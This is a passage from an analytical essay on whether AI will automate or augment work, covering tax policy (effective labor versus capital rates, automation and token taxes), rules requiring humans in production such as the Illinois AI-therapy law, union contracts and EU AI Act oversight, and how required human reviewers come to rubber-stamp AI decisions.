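- Societies with no contact develop similar things. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, tax collectors and a professional army, as Spain did.
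- Societies can restrain a technology if they have a good substitute for it. The United States could limit nuclear power because it had coal and gas, but many countries built nuclear weapons because nothing else was as powerful.
- Full automation has no good substitute. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

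They conclude that people can only decide whether to bring full automation about themselves or wait for others to do it.

Drago calls this "technocalvinism", after the doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born. He points out that the Aztecs knew about wheels and put them on toys, but didn't use them for transport. He also objects that nothing could disprove the theory. If a society rejects a technology, Barnett and colleagues can always say the technology's advantages weren't decisive, or that too little time has passed.

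His main example of successful steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidized it while it was uncompetitive, and it now competes with fossil fuels on cost. This shows that money and effort can change which technology wins. But solar power won customers by supplying the same electricity more cheaply. Augmentation is harder to make competitive because its cost includes a person's wage, which doesn't fall with manufacturing experience as the price of solar panels does. Augmentation therefore has to keep producing better results than automation alone, by enough to pay for the person.

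Barnett and colleagues also concede that we may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and that only giving it up entirely seems beyond us. Drago and Laine's strategy could still work even if full automation is certain to come eventually, because they only want enough time for ordinary people to acquire a stake in AI.

Barnett and colleagues answer that delay would be a mistake, because full automation could bring cures that greatly extend billions of lives. Delaying such cures would be a serious harm, but this argument is about whether to steer, and no longer about whether anyone can. Both sides have a business interest in the answer. Mechanize's essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers, and Drago co-founded a company to build the alternative.

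### What slows replacement

**Unreliability** is the most immediate obstacle. Suppose a thousand cleaning robots each get stuck once a day, and a person needs ten minutes to free one. Freeing them all takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. If each robot replaced one cleaner, the company still needs 21 people, down from a thousand.

People who check AI's work may also lose their jobs before AI stops making mistakes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a study by Bastani and Cachon, which finds that as AI gets more reliable, getting people to oversee it well becomes prohibitively expensive. A reviewer who approves everything without checking is soon caught if the system makes a mistake in one case out of ten, but can go unnoticed for weeks if it makes one in ten thousand. The employer may then decide to save the reviewer's salary.

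**Liability** can keep a person in the job even when the AI is nearly always right. Suppose a hospital saves $10 on each scan by letting an AI read it alone, but the AI misses one more tumor per 50,000 scans than a radiologist would. If each missed tumor costs the hospital $1 million in damages, the extra misses cost $20 per scan, and the hospital should keep the radiologist. But if the AI misses fewer tumors than the radiologist, liability becomes another reason to use it alone.

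**Tacit knowledge** is what people learn from experience and never write down. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Users with at least 15 years of experience gave a lower estimate of the share of their tasks that AI could do than users in their first year, by about 10 percentage points. When asked what AI would never be able to do, people most often mentioned work that needs judgment and an understanding of the situation. These are the opinions of people whose jobs are at stake, but they are consistent with the mistakes that Epoch found. Tacit knowledge will protect workers less if employers record how experts work and train AI on those records.

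**Deliberate restraint** has worked before, though usually under easier conditions. No country has allowed human cloning to become an industry. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades to bring any advantage, so countries have lost little so far by forgoing it, and this seems right. Their example of nuclear weapons supports their case less well, because only nine countries have them and several others could have built them but chose not to. A copied AI model is much easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant, so limits on AI would probably have to focus on the large data centers that train and run the best models.

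### What companies and workers are doing

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into two groups. In automation, a user hands over a task with little further input, as in "translate this document". In augmentation, the user works on the task with Claude, learns from it, or asks it to check something. Ordinary chat did not move toward automation between November 2025 and February 2026. Augmentation accounted for 52 percent of conversations in November and automation for 45 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Augmentation was at 53 percent in February, according to PPC Land.

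In September 2025, Anthropic found that automation made up 77 percent of Claude use by businesses that build it into their own software. Anthropic's March 2026 report says the share then fell sharply, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic's report also says that coding was moving from chat to more automated workflows.

The June report shows that how much people delegate depends on the product. A blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat, but only one instruction in Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude work as an agent. People will probably delegate more as they switch from chat to agents, even if their tasks stay the same. Anthropic found that in coding sessions, people make about 70 percent of the decisions about what to build and 20 percent of the decisions about how to build it.

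These data cover one company's products and don't show what happens to anyone's job. If a translator hands Claude a routine contract, the index would count the request as automation, even if the translator uses the time saved to take on a difficult novel. It would count a manager's close work with Claude as augmentation, even if the department then no longer needs an analyst.

Payroll records come closer to showing what happens to jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data on 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, up to June 2026, and found no widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 11 percent since November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations had grown about 10 percent. Employment in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace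 with the less exposed ones, compared with a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, as in Anthropic's interviews. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to complement their work. This is the best evidence so far that the difference between automating and complementing work matters outside economic models.

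Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in their summary that they can't tell from the data how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show a smaller difference than the payroll data.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that studies using other data and methods have found varied results. However, US government records show broadly similar patterns by age and industry.

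Anthropic may be an early example of where this leads. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents in interactive use worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Junior technical staff made up a smaller share of the company's hires. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even nontechnical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. For now this makes the remaining employees more valuable, but it also gives the company a strong reason to find a way for agents to work without anyone reading their output.

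## Taxes and subsidies that favor hiring people

Governments tax both workers and machines, so they can change which one a firm chooses without banning either. The United States taxes workers much more heavily. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) combines the relevant taxes and deductions into a single effective rate for each, and estimates 25.5 percent for labor and 5 percent for software and equipment.

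Most of the labor rate comes from payroll taxes, at 15.3 percent of a typical salary, and income tax, at about 10 percent. Some of what employers spend on benefits is also lost, since workers value a dollar of health insurance or pension contributions at only about 65 cents. Including the welfare payments people give up when they take a job raises the rate to 33.5 percent.

The rate on software and equipment fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to about 10 percent in the 2010s, and to 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. About half of this decline came from more generous depreciation rules. A firm normally deducts the cost of a machine from its taxable profit over several years, but "bonus depreciation" lets it deduct some or all of the cost at once. Suppose a firm that pays 21 percent tax on its profits buys $1 million of software. With a full write-off it saves $210,000 in the first year,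 instead of, say, $42,000 a year for five years. The total is the same, but the firm gets the money sooner. If it borrowed to buy the software, it can also deduct the interest, which can turn the tax into a subsidy.

The 2017 reform allowed the full write-off only through 2022. The write-off returned permanently in 2025, according to the MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026). The 25.5 and 5 percent that the Stone Center gives as today's rates are estimates from the 2020 paper, though 5 percent is plausible now that the full write-off is back.

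### A worker, a machine and an AI system

Suppose a worker can do a task for $100 before tax and a machine can do it for $115. The worker is the more efficient choice. But if taxes add 25.5 percent to the cost of the worker and 5 percent to the cost of the machine, the worker costs $125.50 and the machine costs $120.75, so the firm buys the machine.

This calculation treats effective rates like sales taxes, which is a simplification. The 25.5 percent is a share of what the employer pays, so giving a worker $100 after tax costs the employer about $134. The 5 percent applies only to the investor's return, which is a small part of what software costs each year, so it would add only about a dollar to the $115. A more exact calculation would therefore favor the machine even more.

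The simplest remedy is to tax the worker and the machine at the same rate, since the worker then costs less whatever the rate is. If that is politically impossible, Acemoglu and colleagues propose an automation tax of 10.15 percent. With this tax, a firm automates a task only if automation cuts the task's cost by more than 10.15 percent. The machine in the example cuts it by only 3.8 percent, so the firm keeps the worker.

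But suppose an AI system can do the task for $10. It costs $10.50 after the ordinary tax, about 92 percent less than the worker, so the firm still adopts it. To make the AI system as expensive as the worker, the government would have to add a tax of $115, more than eleven times the system's price. A wage subsidy that closed the same gap would have to cover 92 percent of the cost of employing the worker.

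An automation tax of this size therefore protects workers from machines that are only slightly cheaper than they are, but does almost nothing to protect them from AI that is much cheaper. Acemoglu and colleagues intended this, because they want to stop "so-so automation", which puts people out of work without making production much cheaper. Society loses very little by giving up such a machine, and it gains a lot from an extra job when taxes and other frictions already keep employment too low.

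According to a footnote in the paper, this argument assumes that firms have already automated everything worth automating, so automating the next task would save almost nothing. If the limit is instead what machines can do, automating the next task could save a lot, and the case for taxing it may disappear. This is often the situation with AI. When a new model can do a task that no earlier model could, it may do it for a small fraction of a salary.

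### Where the recommended rates come from

The paper's optimal rates are 18.22 percent on labor and 26.65 percent on capital, so the government would tax machines more than people. They follow from two formulas:

K/(1 − K) = m/e

L/(1 − L) = m/f − (1 − m)w

- K and L are the tax rates on capital and labor.
- e and f measure how strongly the supply of capital and labor responds to taxes. The paper uses 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labor. A value of 0.7 means that people work about 0.7 percent more when the share of their pay they keep rises by 1 percent.
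- w is 0.15 and stands for frictions that keep employment too low even without taxes. The paper bases it on how much people's earnings fall when they lose a job.
- m reflects how much revenue the government needs. The published rates imply a value of about 0.236.

For capital, 0.236/0.65 is 0.363, which corresponds to a tax rate of about 26.6 percent. For labor, 0.236/0.7 is 0.337, and subtracting 0.115 for the frictions leaves about 0.223, or a tax rate of 18.2 percent. Without the frictions, the two rates would be nearly equal.

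The model predicts these changes:

| Reform | Employment | Labor share | Net output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal taxes on labor and capital | +4.02% | +0.78 points | +0.44% |
| Automation tax of 10.15% alone | +1.14% | +1.93 points | −0.10% |
| Automation tax of 13.07% and slightly lower labor tax | +1.96% | +2.54 points | +0.20% |

The table starts from the tax system of the 2010s, when the rate on capital was 10 percent, so it doesn't show exactly what the same reforms would do today. The automation tax raises the labor share more than the optimal taxes do, but it creates fewer jobs. Even the largest increase in the labor share is only from 56 to 58.5 percent. The reforms are worthwhile, but they wouldn't do much to keep people essential if AI could do most work cheaply.

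The results also depend heavily on how capital responds to taxes. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick calls the paper's value of 0.65 nonstandard and cites a study with estimates between 6 and 14. If 6 is used in the formula and nothing else changes, the optimal tax on capital falls below 4 percent. Acemoglu replied that the best estimates are about 0.7. The paper's finding that the tax code favors machines still holds at a value of 1, which is far below the range Zwick cites.

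Zwick also cites evidence, which predates today's AI, that bonus depreciation may not have hurt workers as a group. Firms that bought more equipment because of it also spent more on wages, and employment in the affected areas held steady or rose. One study found that these firms employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones.

In the model, tax cuts on capital do create jobs, but the cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost about $163,000 in lost revenue per job. Cutting payroll taxes by the same total amount would have created more than three times as many jobs, at about $46,000 each.

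### Models that recommend smaller taxes

Other economists have calculated lower robot taxes, mostly because they ask how to help the workers who lose from automation instead of how to raise employment. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017), robots replace people in routine occupations and make everyone else more productive. The government wants to give money to routine workers, but it can see only what people earn, not what work they can do. A programmer could therefore work a few hours a week, earn as little as an assembly worker, and collect the same help. A robot tax narrows the gap between their wages, which makes this less tempting and lets the government give routine workers more.

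The best tax in this model is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the third. It then falls to zero because the routine workers who were too old to change occupation have retired and younger people have been able to choose other work. That result depends on other work being available. By definition, robots in the model never replace non-routine workers, so the eventual tax of zero is a poor guide to taxing AI that can also do non-routine work such as programming.

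The MIT economists Costinot and Werning recommend a tax of between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). They base this on estimates of how robots have affected wages at different income levels rather than on detailed assumptions about technology. Werning says that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The best tax may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot can have less effect on inequality than the one before. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning also find that technological progress remains welcome even when the government can redistribute the gains only imperfectly.

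The 10.15 percent rate applies only to tasks at which people still have an advantage, while the others apply to robots in general, so they are not estimates of the same tax. More importantly, the models include income, inequality and employment, but not workers' leverage. Someone who also values leverage could reasonably want a higher tax, but would have to accept a larger loss of output.

### Taxes on the use of AI

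Few of the current American proposals resemble the taxes in these models. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists taxes on data centers, chips, data and AI companies, and a smaller group of automation taxes that employers would pay. In June, Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) described proposals that Congress was considering, ranging from a tax on tokens to one on the energy that data centers use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies often charge by the token.

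Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) announced a bill in August that would tax AI tokens to fund jobs, with two other House Democrats as sponsors. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that the revenue would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. People would miss this work if it stopped. But the workers' pay would depend on the government continuing to spend the money, so the tax would protect their incomes better than their leverage.

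A token tax doesn't distinguish between augmentation and automation. A translator who uses a million tokens to check difficult passages would pay the same tax as an agency that uses a million tokens to produce translations without a translator. The tax would make AI more expensive relative to people, but it would also discourage the use of tools that help people stay competitive.

Even choosing a unit to tax is difficult. A bill by Senator Mark Kelly would tax "computational processing" and defines one unit as 10 kilobytes of data, which Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, considers an odd choice. Ten kilobytes is about 1,700 words of plain text, while an hour of video can take up a gigabyte. If the tax simply counted data, the tax on processing an hour of security footage might be 100,000 times the tax on drafting a short contract, even though the software drafting the contract could easily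 have replaced the more expensive worker.

In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, the economist Raghuram Rajan proposes starting with a low token tax and raising it gradually as governments learn how firms respond. He would combine it with a tax credit for training workers. A firm could use a third of the credit in each year that the worker stayed employed, even at another firm. If the credit for teaching a clerk to manage AI agents were $3,000, the firm would get $1,000 for each of those years. Governments could also let firms use the credit only against the token tax, so firms that use a lot of AI would have the most reason to train people.

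Rajan's plan rewards firms for keeping people employable, which a token tax alone doesn't do. However, a firm might claim the credit for training it would have provided anyway, and $1,000 a year is too little to stop a firm from replacing a worker when AI can do the job for a tenth of the salary.

### Buying and funding tools that work with people

Governments can also increase demand for augmenting tools by buying them. Acemoglu and colleagues, in their essay on pro-worker AI, recommend starting with health care and education, which account for about 18 and 6 percent of the US economy. Government insurance programs paid for 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion in US health care spending in 2023, and public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools. Developers who want to sell to hospitals and schools therefore have to consider what the government will pay for.

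In 2009 only about 10 percent of US hospitals had electronic health records. The federal government began paying hospitals that adopted them and penalizing those that didn't, and within a decade nearly all hospitals had them. The government could similarly use Medicare, its health insurance program for older people, to pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI to handle harder cases. This would create a market for tools that make nurses more capable, though it might also take work from doctors.

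Electronic records are a favorable example because an official can easily check whether a hospital has them. It is much harder to check whether a diagnostic tool makes a nurse more skilled or only tells the nurse what to type. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that federal and state governments lack the expertise to make such decisions, and suggest creating a federal AI office to advise other agencies.

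Research grants could help with this problem. Scientists still know too little about how to design AI that improves people's decisions and helps them learn, and companies have limited reason to find out if their customers want automation. The 2020 tax paper adds an argument for subsidizing research even after the tax code is neutral. If past tax breaks led developers to learn a lot about automation, continuing in that direction will be cheaper for them. A temporary subsidy could help alternatives catch up, as it has with clean energy.

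The US government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is enough to make a difference. But close to 70 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States went to industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Grants are more likely to produce better designs and tests than to change what the largest companies build.

Prizes would let the government reward results without choosing a company in advance. It might offer $50 million for a tool that helps newly qualified nurses recognize sepsis as reliably as experienced ones, and leaves them better at it than before when the tool is switched off. The second requirement would exclude tools that merely give instructions. But even if a company built such a tool, hospitals might prefer a cheaper system that needs no nurse. Most competitors would also fail, and Acemoglu and colleagues doubt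 that many failures among publicly funded firms would be politically acceptable in the United States.

### Defining automation

An automation tax requires officials to decide which purchases replace people. The US tax code distinguishes buildings, equipment and software, but the economist Lawrence Katz, in another comment on the 2020 paper, points out that these categories give little information about tasks. A program that helps an accountant and one that replaces an accountant can both count as software. The same program can also help accountants at one firm and replace them at another, and an update can change what it does after the firm has paid the tax.

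An automation tax would give firms a strong incentive to describe every purchase as augmentation. Zwick notes that bonus depreciation has created an industry of consultants, with its own professional society, who help companies relabel parts of buildings as assets that qualify for faster write-offs. An automation tax would create much more of this work, because the purpose of a computer program is easier to dispute than the classification of part of a building.

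The government could instead tax firms that reduce their workforce after investing in machines, but this could also tax firms that cut jobs because they lost a customer, and it would miss growing firms that use AI to avoid hiring. Katz considers it more practical to subsidize the wages of workers whom automation threatens. In the discussion of the paper, Acemoglu accepted that the practicality of an automation tax needs more thought. If it proves unworkable, he would reduce the tax breaks for capital and cut payroll taxes, neither of which requires defining automation.

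### Relocation and lost output

A tax on data centers gives companies a reason to build them abroad. A tax on the use of AI avoids this problem, because a firm in Ohio would owe it wherever the computers were. But Rajan warns that governments would find it harder to track payments to foreign AI providers than to domestic ones. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may make no such payments.

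Firms could also move the work abroad or lose customers to foreign rivals that don't pay the tax. Katz cites a study of France in which automation increased employment in industries that faced international competition, but not in others. A French manufacturer that didn't automate might have lost orders to a foreign factory and had to cut jobs. An automation tax would therefore be safer for services bought locally, such as nursing care, than for goods that compete on world markets.

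The loss of output depends on which automation the tax prevents. In the 2020 model, the 10.15 percent tax reduces net output by only 0.1 percent, because it stops only automation that was hardly worth doing. Stopping the $10 AI system would reduce output far more, because society would spend $100 on something it could have for $10. Officials could also mistake an important invention for so-so automation. Katz gives the example of self-driving trucks, which might at first save little and put many drivers out of work, but could later make long-distance transport cheap enough to create new markets and more local delivery jobs.

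### Can officials choose the right technology?

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favors free markets, objects to steering itself. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that planners don't know enough to pick good technologies or foresee their long-run effects. Spreadsheets created new careers in financial analysis, though they might have looked like a threat to accountants. A government that favored tools for existing jobs could prevent such careers from appearing. AEI also thinks the market failure that steering is supposed to correct is much less clear than in the case of pollution, where companies don't pay for the damage they cause.

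AEI's objection gives little reason to keep taxing labor at 25.5 percent and software at 5 percent. The government itself created this price distortion, and making the rates more equal doesn't require anyone to predict which tools will help workers. Acemoglu told the Brookings Institution that an advantage of removing such distortions is that decisions about automation stay in the private sector.

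One could also argue that workers' loss of leverage is a market failure, because a firm that replaces its workers may reduce other workers' political influence without paying for it. But nobody has measured this harm well enough to base a tax on it.

AEI's objection is stronger against grants and prizes, because officials have to decide in advance what to reward. They can limit the damage by funding several approaches, testing the results with real workers, and ending support for tools that don't help. But the government can't avoid choosing when it is the buyer. Medicare has to decide how much to pay for a diagnosis by a doctor, by a nurse using AI, and by AI alone, and those prices will influence which tools developers build.

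## Rules that require a person in production

Taxes and subsidies change the cost of employing people, but a government can also require employers to use a person, and a union can negotiate the same requirement into a contract. In *Will AI take everyone's job?*, Rougeot argues that AI's effect on jobs will result from millions of decisions about whether to use it, and that governments exist to shape such decisions. She expects many governments to set red lines, and mentions proposals for a "human job reserve".

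Rules of this kind can demand that a person:

- perform a task, such as writing a script;
- approve a decision before it takes effect;
- hold a license and answer for the result;
- be present, for example in the cab of a truck;
- own or direct the enterprise.

### Therapists and screenwriters

Illinois combined three of these demands in August 2025, when it restricted AI in psychotherapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. AI may schedule appointments, process insurance claims and prepare notes, but may not counsel clients or make therapeutic decisions. It may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it, and the professional stays fully responsible for what the software does. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

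The law exempts public self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. It therefore probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that people confide in, so a therapist could lose clients to such a chatbot without anyone breaking the law.

Screenwriters have protected their work by contract. Under the terms that ended their 2023 strike, AI can't count as a writer, and most series must hire at least three writer-producers, with more writers for longer seasons (DLA Piper, 2023). The staffing rule doesn't apply if one writer or team writes every episode. The new contract keeps the AI protections until May 2030 and adds a requirement that studios notify the guild when they license scripts to train commercial AI (Writers Guild of America, *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, 2026). In June, actors ratified a four-year contract that their union's leaders say protects them against synthetic performers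 (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026).

A minimum for each series can't stop a studio from making fewer series. If a studio goes from 40 series to 25, the number of writer-producers it has to hire falls from 120 to 75. The guild reports that the industry's contraction has already reduced the number of jobs.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it.

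The article mostly doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The clearest exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions for police and border control. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

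### Truck drivers and dockworkers

Until this year, California banned companies from testing or deploying autonomous trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds, so every heavy truck in the state needed a driver. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the end of that ban in April. Trucking Dive reports that a manufacturer must now log 500,000 miles in each of two phases, the first with a safety driver and the second without, before it can apply to operate commercially. Fifty trucks each driving 500 miles a day would finish the safety-driver phase in 20 days.

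By August, Aurora and Kodiak had permission to start testing (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued the state over the new rules the same month. The industry argues that driverless trucks will save lives and ease a driver shortage, while critics call them dangerous and expect them to destroy jobs (Jenkins, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). The federal government is also preparing for driverless trucks, with plans for national regulations and interstate freight corridors (Lockridge, 2026, *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking*).

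Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have a much stronger rule. USMX and ILA's *Master Contract*, between port employers and the International Longshoremen's Association, runs until September 30, 2030. FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* puts the number of workers it covers at 24,000 and their pay raise at 62 percent over six years. Its main terms on technology are:

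- Employers may not build terminals or use container-handling equipment "devoid of human interaction", and may not operate ship-to-shore cranes remotely.
- They may not introduce new technology until they agree with the union on staffing or complete a procedure that can end in arbitration.
- Each newly deployed yard crane needs at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.
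- An employer that violates these terms pays $10,000 a day. If it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labor.

The contract also continues a royalty that employers have paid since 1960 on each ton of containerized cargo that union members didn't pack or unpack. Containers let shippers pack cargo far from the pier, which took work away from dockworkers, and the royalty gives dockworkers a share of the savings. Some of the money supplements their wages and some pays for their health care.

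### Human owners and directors

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine propose banning AI systems from owning assets, including shares, and from serving as board members or executives. They admit that this sounds silly now, but they want the principle in law before AI is good enough for companies to try giving it these roles.

Some laws already limit the legal roles AI can hold. Delaware, where most of the largest US companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person. A broader ban would be easy to adopt today because no company would have to dismiss an AI director.

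The proposal would require companies to have human owners and directors, but not many of them. If each of a country's thousand largest companies had one human owner, one human director and no other staff, the country would comply. A director who signed whatever an AI system recommended would also comply. The ban would therefore guard against AI systems accumulating property, but it would help ordinary people keep their leverage only if many of them were owners.

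### Court rulings on dismissal

Chinese courts have limited how employers may replace existing employees. A technology company in Hangzhou automated the work of an employee named Zhou and offered him a demotion. When he refused, it dismissed him and offered him 311,695 yuan, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances". The court ruled that the company's reasons didn't meet the legal conditions, and added that companies can't unilaterally lay people off or cut their pay because of technological progress, as Fortune (2026) reported.

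Decisions in other cities have been similar. Taylor Wessing (2026) describes an arbitration case about a map-data collector in Beijing whose employer had switched to automated collection. A Guangzhou court awarded an employee named Wei 35,000 yuan on top of 41,000 in severance, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026). The judge said companies should offer other positions or training before ending a contract.

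These rulings make replacement more expensive but don't prevent it. If an employee costs 10,000 yuan a month and AI does the work for almost nothing, the savings cover an extra 35,000 yuan in less than four months. The rulings also don't protect people the company never hires. OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) notes that China's leaders are pushing industries to adopt AI widely.

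### Firemen on diesel locomotives

On a steam locomotive, the fireman tended the fire and kept up the steam while the engineer drove. A diesel locomotive has no fire to tend. In 1937, when American railroads owned only a few hundred diesels, they agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on all but the smallest. The agreement cost them little at the time and avoided a fight.

By 1960 diesels had replaced nearly all the steam locomotives, but the railroads were still paying for firemen on almost every train. They estimated the cost at around $200 million a year, while they were losing freight to trucks. The union argued that a fireman was a second lookout and could take over if the engineer collapsed. A presidential commission disagreed in 1962, concluding that diesels could run safely without firemen on freight trains and in rail yards.

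The railroads then announced they would begin eliminating the jobs, and the unions threatened a national strike. In August 1963, hours before the deadline, Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration, which it had never done before in peacetime. The arbitrators let the railroads eliminate about 90 percent of firemen's positions in freight and yard service. Firemen with at least ten years' service could generally stay, while those with less than two received severance pay. After the award expired in 1966, the union tried to restore the jobs. A 1972 agreement settled the dispute by protecting the remaining firemen and letting the number of positions fall as they left.

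The firemen gained about 26 years of nearly full protection, and many had time to retire or become engineers. Railroads and their customers paid for it. The rule ended because its cost had grown with every new diesel and the firemen couldn't convince the commission that they were still needed.

Diesel trains could have run even if every fireman had stayed home. The unions' threat was serious because it came from whole train crews, and the railroads still needed the other crew members.

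### How a required person stops mattering

Rules that require a person's approval can fail even when everyone obeys them. Suppose an insurer must have a person approve each decision its AI system makes. At first the reviewer reads every file, but the system is right 98 times out of 100, so reading rarely changes anything. The reviewer can agree with one click but must write an explanation to disagree. The reviewer's manager asks why other reviewers are faster. After a few months the reviewer reads only the summaries, and eventually approves decisions without reading anything.

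In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make agencies more comfortable using faulty algorithms while shifting the blame for mistakes to the employees who use them. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to show that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works.

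More recent experiments support his pessimism. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. In a 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals making hiring or lending decisions were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as one designed to be fair.

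A real insurer has operated much like the imaginary one. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after a computer system flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed this account of the process.

Even a conscientious reviewer can't keep up if the number of decisions grows fast enough. Suppose a reviewer handles 20 cases in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes ten minutes. AI then makes it possible to process 2,000 cases a day.

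| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per day | 20 | 2,000 |
| Time available per case | 24 minutes | 14.4 seconds |
| Cases the reviewer can check properly | All 20 | 48, or 2.4% |
| Wrong decisions per day, if 1% are wrong | 0.2 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions that get no proper check | 0 | About 19.5 |

Checking every case would take 42 reviewers. Article 14 does not limit how many cases one person may oversee, so an employer has little reason to hire the other 41. The dockworkers' contract protects jobs better because it requires one operator for each crane, so adding cranes means adding operators.

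A fixed ratio makes the rule harder to evade, but it also gives companies more reason to go elsewhere. California's ban on heavy autonomous trucks protected drivers only in that state. While it was in force, developers made significant progress in states such as Texas, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Dockworkers have had a similar problem with the levies that fund their benefits. Cargo once carried a combined charge of $5.10 a ton. The union and employers recognized that this made it harder for carriers using union labor to compete on some routes. In 2015 they cut the charge to 55 cents a ton for Caribbean trade through ports in Florida and on the Gulf.

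Where companies can't leave, their incentive to get the rule changed grows as they use more machines. Suppose a truck that can drive itself covers 100,000 miles a year, and a mandatory driver adds $1 a mile. With 100 trucks, the rule costs the industry $10 million a year. With 100,000 trucks, it costs $10 billion, enough to fund a lot of lobbying. *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (Mishra, 2026) reports that California's governor vetoed a bill against driverless heavy trucks in 2023. The state then spent more than two years writing rules to allow them.

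### Real contributions and legal positions

Some of these rules protect the jobs of people whose absence would make the product worse or more dangerous. An employer might remove them anyway if customers or bystanders bore the harm. Suppose an AI therapist missed warning signs of suicide that a trained person would have noticed. The company would save a salary while its clients took the risk, and a law like the one in Illinois would prevent that.

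Other rules create a job that production doesn't need, like the fireman's on a diesel freight train. The two kinds are often hard to tell apart, because a rule's supporters may want to protect both the public and jobs. When Illinois restricted AI therapy, the state licensing department's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025) said the law would protect patients and therapists' jobs.

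The most direct way to find out whether a required person contributes is to see what happens without them. California's mileage requirement does something like this for drivers, since the second half million miles, driven without them, should show whether trucks become less safe. To test reviewers, an employer could slip 50 known errors into a month's cases. Catching 40 would mean a reviewer contributes a good deal, while catching only two would mean the reviewer is there mainly because the law requires a signature.

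A required signature can still give its holder leverage. If the law demanded that a radiologist sign every scan, radiologists could shut down screening by refusing to sign, even if AI read the scans better than they did. But the legislature could end that strike by removing the requirement. It couldn't end a surgeons' strike that way if nobody else, human or machine, could operate.

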